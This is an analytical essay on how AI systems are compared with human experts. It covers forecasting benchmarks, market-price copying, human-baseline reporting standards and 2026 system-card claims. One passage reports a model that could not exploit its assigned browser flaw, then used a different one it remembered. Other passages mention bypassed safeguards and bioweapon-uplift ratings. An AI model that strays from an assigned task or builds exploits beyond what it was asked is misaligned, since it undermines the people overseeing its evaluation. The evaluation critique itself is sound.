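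The human baseline comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with public code, Dominus (2026) reports that 39 of them made forecasts, on a single date, 21 July 2024. AI systems have kept entering new rounds since then, so the best systems of 2026 have never answered the same questions as the superforecasters.

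To compare them anyway, the institute adjusts for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the forecaster's squared error. On the 57 market questions that have been settled, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

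In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put the humans 0.017 ahead and projected parity around November 2026. The new top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The test for a difference from the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

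That lead is tiny by Dominus's figures from August, which put Cassi's adjusted score on market questions at −0.0220, or 0.0047 better than the superforecasters'. Combining the two published ranges gives a 95% range for the difference that runs from roughly 0.020 in the humans' favour to 0.029 in Cassi's. Cassi was also the best of several hundred entries, and the winner of a field that large has usually benefited from luck as well as skill.

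In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasters had many questions and little time, and did not work in teams. About eight people answered each question, whereas the company normally assigns at least 16, who can discuss their reasons and update their forecasts. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the complaint is fair. The 2024 scores come from superforecasters working individually and in a hurry, and probably understate what they can do.

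Claims of parity from before July 2026 had weaker support. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench questions, but this result came from a backtest on two rounds that had already been settled. The paper found leakage in 1.65% of the system's search results. At that rate, a system that reads 100 results per question would retrieve an average of more than one leaky result for each.

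### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus compares people and bots on the same questions during the same week. It reports that in its spring 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 questions about events in the following months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Metaculus picks Pros for their past accuracy and for how clearly they explain their reasoning. The Pros had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of those three days and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

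To choose the bot team, Metaculus ranked 173 bots on questions that the Pros did not answer and took the top ten. A bot that had merely been lucky on the selection questions would lose that advantage on the others. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happened, the bots' score was

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

For example, if the bots said 60% and the Pros 70%, the bots scored about −15. Zero means equal accuracy.

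| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its range in the table was calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. The mid-2025 bots assigned the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the Pros did, as a geometric average. By summer 2026 the shortfall was 0.3%, and the data were consistent with anything from a 6% disadvantage to a 6% advantage for the bots.

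The bots had almost certainly improved a great deal by 2026, although the questions also changed from season to season. The best people still did slightly better than the best individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, and the Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Human and AI forecasts also seem to have become more alike. The 95% range for spring 2026 is less than half as wide as the range for mid-2025, although the number of questions was similar. One possible reason is that people now use the same tools. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Pros did so, their score is no longer a purely human baseline.

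### Copying a good crowd

A forecaster can get a good score by reading the news sooner, by copying people who forecast well, or by judging the same facts better. ForecastBench lets researchers measure the value of copying because its tournament questions come with the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

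ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same market questions, once with the market price and once without it. Dominus compared 2,916 pairs of forecasts from these runs. The benchmark reports results as a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score shifted back to the usual scale. The last column shows the figures converted back to *B*.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | *B* |
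|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price exactly | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the price, these models did hardly better than someone who always answers 50%. With it, they did much better, but still worse than if they had just repeated the price. GPT-4.5 was an extreme case of copying. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it gave the exact price for 26 of 122 questions.

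These figures include older models, and the models lacked the search tools that tournament entries have. A market price was therefore their main source of both recent news and other people's judgement, and the gain of nearly 17 points combines the two effects. To separate them, ForecastBench would have to give some models a news summary without any odds.

Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price on the due date. No entry was shown to be better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before that correction. Dominus defends the uncorrected figures, arguing that other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. This defence is weak for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its position on the same leaderboard.

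So Cassi probably adds some information beyond the market price, about as much as the superforecasters did. It is unclear how, because outside teams don't publish what their systems read. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a company preprint, estimates that ordinary leading models added close to none across 25 rounds, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round with human forecasters.

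A test by the Financial Times also points to copying. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the newspaper compared forecasts by an AI system, the market and superforecasters of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and before one meeting it explained that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The superforecasters did better. In September 2025 they were certain of a rate cut, which did happen, while market prices implied a probability of a little over 90%. But on a single decision, forecasting 100% instead of 92% changes the Brier score by only 0.006, so it takes many decisions to show better judgement.

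Paleka and colleagues suggest giving everyone the crowd's forecast and scoring only the improvement on it. A forecaster who copies the crowd then gets zero, however accurate the crowd is.

### Fresher news and better judgement

ForecastBench's prices also give an unusually clean estimate of how much fresh news improves forecasts. On 3,175 settled market questions, the price shown to forecasters had a Brier score of 0.0843, while the price ten days later, on the due date, had a score of 0.0767. The market and questions are the same, so most of the 0.0076 improvement presumably comes from ten more days of news. This improvement is larger than Cassi's lead over the superforecasters. A system that fetched the latest price on the due date could gain that much over one that used the supplied price, even if its judgment were no better.

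In the Metaculus contests, the bots could read the news from the final hours before a question closed. A Pro could revise a forecast until then, but one who answered on the first day and never revised had information up to three days older. The Pros had much more time to think and could learn from one another. The near tie in 2026 therefore reflects different advantages on each side, which may have roughly cancelled out.

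Metaculus has also varied the bots' search tools. In the spring, eleven of its own bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, but differed in how they found news, and one did no research. The best two averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points against the other bots, and the bot without research scored lower. However, the 95% ranges of the bot without research and the second-best bot, AskNews, overlapped, so the benefit of searching is still uncertain. Because all eleven bots answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would be a more sensitive test.

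Extra reasoning made a clearer difference. Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and the higher setting scored better in all eight comparisons. If effort made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen once in 256 times, but they aren't fully independent because they used the same questions. GPT-5.1's average rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points with the same instructions and the same news service, so fresher news or a better crowd probably doesn't explain the gain. The gain shows that a model's own processing of the facts affects its score, but not that the model processes them better than a person would.

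De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, thinks that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's and that its main advantage is the amount of research it can do. He writes that AI systems have caught up by replacing guesswork with research, and that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. A person could have found and translated the same documents, but few would have spent the time.

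Researchers could test this by giving Pros and bots the same file of news and statistics about an open question, with no odds or crowd forecasts in it, and collecting both forecasts in the same hour. They could then repeat the test with the crowd's forecast added, and again with free search. If the bots trailed the Pros in the first condition and caught up in the last, de Neufville would be right.

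### Forecasting once or every hour

The number of forecasts matters too. Suppose a person and a bot both forecast 30% on the day a question opens, and the question stays open for ten days. After three days, a minister announces the event, and anyone who reads the news would now say 95%. The bot checks every hour and changes its forecast at once. The person is busy and never returns to the question, and the event happens.

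If the contest averages the Brier score over all ten days, the person gets 0.49. The bot gets 0.49 for three days and 0.0025 for seven, which averages about 0.15. Both would have given the same probability from the same facts at every moment, so the whole gap comes from the bot having checked the facts again.

Contests differ in how much they reward frequent updating. Metaculus's ordinary peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others, covers the whole time a question is open. In its contests between bots and Pros, Metaculus scores only the forecast that stands when the question closes. This removes the reward for reacting early but still favours whoever checked last. On ForecastBench, each side forecasts a market question only once, so frequent updating can't explain Cassi's result there.

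Profits from betting are even harder to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a founder's account that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A bot that watches hundreds of markets can make a lot of money with ordinary judgement, because it can buy within seconds of an announcement, before anyone has corrected the old price. The article lists speed and diligence among the reasons bots can earn so much without soundly beating the best human forecasters.

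The Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions, also mixes judgement with diligence. People took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's bot came third. On 20 August, a bot led the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. Metaculus could separate judgement from diligence by scoring only the moments when a person and a bot had both forecast within the past hour. It could also alert people to important news and ask them to forecast again. Someone who only wants the best current probability doesn't need this distinction and should probably use the system that checks continuously.

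People and bots can also make the same error, which a comparison between them won't reveal. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and on 20 November Alpöge announced the machine-checked proof described earlier. A 5% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.90, but if both sides make that forecast, their scores are the same.

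## What different capability claims require

A forecasting contest can be good evidence for a company that only wants accurate forecasts but useless to a psychologist who wants to compare human and AI judgement.

People often run four claims about AI together, although each needs a different kind of comparison.

| Claim | Keep equal | Leave in |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does the job better | Cases, deadline and standard of acceptable work | Each side's usual tools, references, colleagues and speed |
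| It reasons better from the same information | Facts, background knowledge, attempts, answer format and, as far as possible, time | Differences in how each side combines the facts |
| It thinks as people do | Questions and answer format, with human limits such as eyesight imposed on the AI | Differences in total score |
| It can produce a dangerous or valuable result | Nothing | Memory, search, speed, repeated attempts and human help |

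A hospital that wants to know whether doctors or software do a job better should let both use the internet, because both will have it at work. It should also compare their speed, since patients are waiting. If a doctor has to check every answer the software gives, the checking should count toward the software's time.

When a claim is about reasoning, search and speed are confounders because either can raise a score without better reasoning. Reasoning claims are the hardest of the four to support because nobody can remove what a model learned in training.

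High scores don't show that a system thinks as people do. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of spotting pedestrians. A driver reads the street signs and knows where people are likely to step out, while a program trained to detect pedestrians has only learned what they look like. The two could spot the same number of pedestrians by different means. Better evidence would come from comparing the mistakes that people and systems make and what makes questions harder for each. On *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, people did best on the visual questions, where models did worst.

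One success can be enough to show that an AI can produce an important result. A drug that works is useful to patients even if the AI tried ten million molecules before finding it. But a claim that AI makes something dangerous easier also needs a comparison with what people could do without it. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, experts rated the model's help with biological and chemical weapons from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

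The claim also determines which version of a model to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside organisations tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5, it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. The resulting scores describe what a customer gets, but they may understate what the underlying model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. For its own tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic partly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

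### Mistakes in both directions

Kevin Weil's announcement about the Erdős problems treated retrieval as reasoning. Microsoft's claim that its AI system was about four times as accurate as doctors has a similar weakness, because those doctors couldn't look anything up.

A model's score on a security test can depend on what it remembers as well as how well it reasons. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and asks it to build a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100%, but warns that exposure to old flaws in training may have inflated it. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different one and used it to take control of the program.

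The 100% score doesn't show how well the model can exploit unfamiliar flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 39% on flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training cut-off. The 61-point drop doesn't measure how much the model relied on memory, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit and OpenAI may have scored the two tests differently.

The attack still matters even though it came from memory, because anyone running that version of the program would have lost control of it all the same. The model can also find new flaws. In a separate test, OpenAI gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents and had it attack a widely used browser. It found several unknown flaws and built a working attack in 29 hours. Experts then noticed that this build of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked the model to adapt the attack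 to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The experts supervised for safety and gave the model no ideas. Running many agents at once probably helped a great deal, and a skilled human team might have done the same in a few months, but neither point makes the browser any safer.

The same applies to useful work. Reading election results in Amharic took Preseen's agent more diligence than judgement, but it improved a forecast.

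### Reporting the human side

A reader can tell which claim a score supports only if the developer describes the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists what that description should contain for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. For each item, it sets a minimum standard and a higher one for full credit.

At minimum, a developer that uses a human baseline must report how many people took part, their qualifications, their scores, how much time they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also explain how the participants were recruited, how uncertain their scores are, how their test differed from the AI's, what motivated them to do well and how long they spent on a typical question. All of this must appear in the developer's own report, even if another organisation tested the participants.

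The rules for the AI's side of the comparison cover prompts, tools, harness and number of runs. The standard suggests that both the average and the highest score will usually be informative, because one dangerous answer can matter even when the typical answer is harmless. Developers should also report what happened when they changed an important condition, such as access to tools, or state that they didn't try changing one.

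A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another reference point. An earlier model is an obvious choice, but the standard warns of a "ratcheting" effect. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, the small increases can add up to a worrying level of ability without any single comparison showing it.

The standard applies to the report, not to the quality of the test. A developer could earn full credit for accurately describing a baseline of five tired students who had ten minutes each. That description would still be useful, because readers would know to ignore the comparison.

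Cowley and colleagues turn Firestone's ideas into practical advice on running the human test, aimed at machine-learning researchers who have never run a psychology experiment. Before choosing the task, researchers should list what it demands of people, such as memory or concentration, and what people bring to it, such as reading or everyday experience. People and the AI should get the same items, or at least items of the same kind and difficulty. A small pilot can show whether people understand the instructions. In the main study, each participant should see the items in random order, and a few very easy items can show who has stopped paying attention. Participants shouldn't belong to the research team. Asking them afterwards how they approached the task may show that some used a shortcut.

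Researchers have made large claims without taking these precautions. Cowley and colleagues mention a study that reported better-than-human image classification after testing only one person.

They suggest leaving out items that people may find too difficult or frustrating, since participants who give up produce poor data. But if the AI's score still includes those items, people will look better than they should. Removing the items from both scores solves that problem, but it may also remove the questions on which the AI's lead is largest.

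Reports are often incomplete on the AI's side as well. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. Differences of that size could easily turn a small AI lead over people into a deficit. The audit relies on databases, which may omit details that the original documents contain.

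### Three documents from September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model in early September 2026 and compared it with people. The table covers one comparison from Anthropic's system card, a group of four from OpenAI's system card, and one from OpenAI's announcement.

| | Anthropic: RNA design | OpenAI: laboratory troubleshooting | OpenAI: ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57 specialists in machine learning for biology | 36, 19 and 12 experts in three tests, number not given for the fourth | Not described |
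| Their sources | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time | People: two to three hours at most. Model: two hours of tool use | Not stated | Not stated |
| Model's attempts | Eight | Not stated | Best score at any reasoning effort |
| Harness | Scientific software, a graphics processor and a million tokens | Various prompts and harnesses, not listed by test | OpenAI's own, with two changed settings |

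None of the three comparisons comes with a description of what the people could look up, which is part of the minimum in the STREAM standard. (The standard doesn't cover games, and a product announcement isn't a system card, so the last column is there for comparison and not as a charge against OpenAI.)

The four troubleshooting tests require identifying what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. OpenAI compares the model with a strong expert, usually one at the 80th percentile. With only 12 experts, that benchmark depends on the two or three who scored highest, so a different group of 12 could have changed it substantially.

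OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers. On a test of 60 questions about hands-on knowledge, GPT-6 Astra got 38 right, or 63%. The experts scored 80%, based on the answer most of them chose for each question. Counting the 16 questions on which the model refused or held back raises its score to 90%. OpenAI presents this figure as an upper bound, which is sensible for a safety decision because the model may be able to answer questions it refuses, but the figure would not show that the model is more knowledgeable than the experts.

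In another test, both companies compare models with the same 36 virologists but use different thresholds. Anthropic uses the virologists' average score of 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of their 80th percentile. The September models exceeded both thresholds, with Mythos 5.1 scoring 58% and Astra 56%, but a model that scored 25% would have matched experts only by Anthropic's measure.

The announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as writing that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity" on ARC-AGI-3. The human baseline represents a good player, so this claim is in one respect too modest, but it holds only under the harness that preserves the model's reasoning. OpenAI mentions its choice of harness in a footnote but does not mention the much lower score under the standard harness.

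### One claim with its conditions

Anthropic concludes from the RNA test that Mythos 5.1 "matches the top US labor-market performers" on tasks like it. Participants receive a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment they know nothing about. They must work out what makes a score high, predict the scores of other sequences and design new sequences that score as high as possible. The data are unpublished, so neither the model nor the humans could have memorised the answers.

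Anthropic set two targets before judging the result. The model's average over its eight attempts could beat the 75th percentile of the people, or it could beat the best person. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 met the first target on both prediction and design. It doesn't report that the model met the second. With its conditions included, the claim might read:

On a test with unpublished RNA data, Claude Mythos 5.1's average score was higher than those of three-quarters of the 57 specialists tested since 2018, and higher than those of nine-tenths of them on the prediction part. One of its eight attempts beat the best specialist at prediction. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens per attempt. The specialists were told to spend no more than two to three hours. Anthropic doesn't report what software or references the specialists used.

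Among 57 people, the 75th percentile is roughly 14th place and the 90th is roughly sixth, so "top performers" is a fair description of the prediction result but generous for the design result.

The test is good evidence that the model can do short design tasks at a specialist's level. It doesn't show that the model reasons better than a person, because a model can write and run far more code in two hours. The missing information about participants' software matters more than usual here, since participants in 2018 had no modern language models to help them and recent ones may have had. The test also doesn't show that the model can do a specialist's whole job, which includes much longer work. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes the model as weak at coming up with new ideas and poor at strategic judgement.

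Few people will read a paragraph of conditions, and a headline has no room for one. But "outscores most specialists on a two-hour RNA test" is about as short as the original claim and much harder to misread.

### The case against heavy controls

Controls add to the cost of a study. In an invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, 15 experts work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. A developer that wanted to test every combination of two levels each of information, time and number of attempts would need eight versions of the study. With new experts for each version, that would cost up to $192,000 for one benchmark. The model might also be out of date before the results came in. Claude Fable 5, for example, was out of date in less than three months, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1.

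Human results stay useful longer than model results. Dyno Therapeutics, the company that runs the RNA test, has been collecting human results since 2018, and Anthropic can compare each new model with them at little extra cost. Most claims also need few controls. A developer who wants to show that a model does a job better than people needs one realistic comparison. Only a claim about reasoning requires a more expensive comparison with more controls, and developers who can't afford one can limit their claim to job performance.

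A second objection is that controls make the task artificial. Doctors normally have references, colleagues and a patient to talk to, and the models people buy come with tools. If complete fairness is impossible, as Canaan and colleagues argue, each new control may make the test less like ordinary work without ever making it completely fair. This is a strong argument against using such tests to decide what a hospital should buy. It is a weaker argument against using them to study reasoning, since researchers often create artificial conditions deliberately, as physicists do when they drop objects in a vacuum.

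### Testing people who work with AI

Other critics think it is a mistake to pit AI against people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop concentrating on whether an AI can replace a person at a task and ask how much more a person can achieve with its help. They believe benchmarks influence what developers build, so rewarding systems for beating people will produce systems that replace them. These contests also fail to measure skills that matter in a partner, such as asking useful questions or admitting uncertainty.

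Their best evidence shows that an AI's own score can be a poor guide to how useful it is. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues, in which making the AI more accurate could make the team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. This argument also fits the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone far outscored the physicians who could use it.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI alone, which they say answer a different question. They propose using these tests for cheap screening, then testing collaboration with simulated users, and using real participants only for systems close to release. The middle stage is the weakest. They acknowledge that simulated users probably show too little human fatigue, emotion and bias, and Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients failed to predict the problems real people had.

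Studies of teams still need controls. If a lawyer with an AI writes a better contract than a lawyer without one, the AI may have supplied a clause the lawyer had forgotten, reasoned better about the dispute or saved enough time for a second draft. To tell these apart, researchers would have to control information and time as before, and also score the lawyer alone and the AI alone. Team studies are therefore likely to cost more than contests. Kulveit and colleagues accept the extra cost and suggest sharing it through common testing platforms.

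In a small study in Anthropic's system card, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

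Anthropic interprets the result to mean that the model largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise. A contest between the model and a biologist could not have shown that. But all five teams had the model, so the generalists might have done nearly as well as the specialists without it. After using the model, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it. Giving the same task to a few teams with only a search engine would have tested that opinion.
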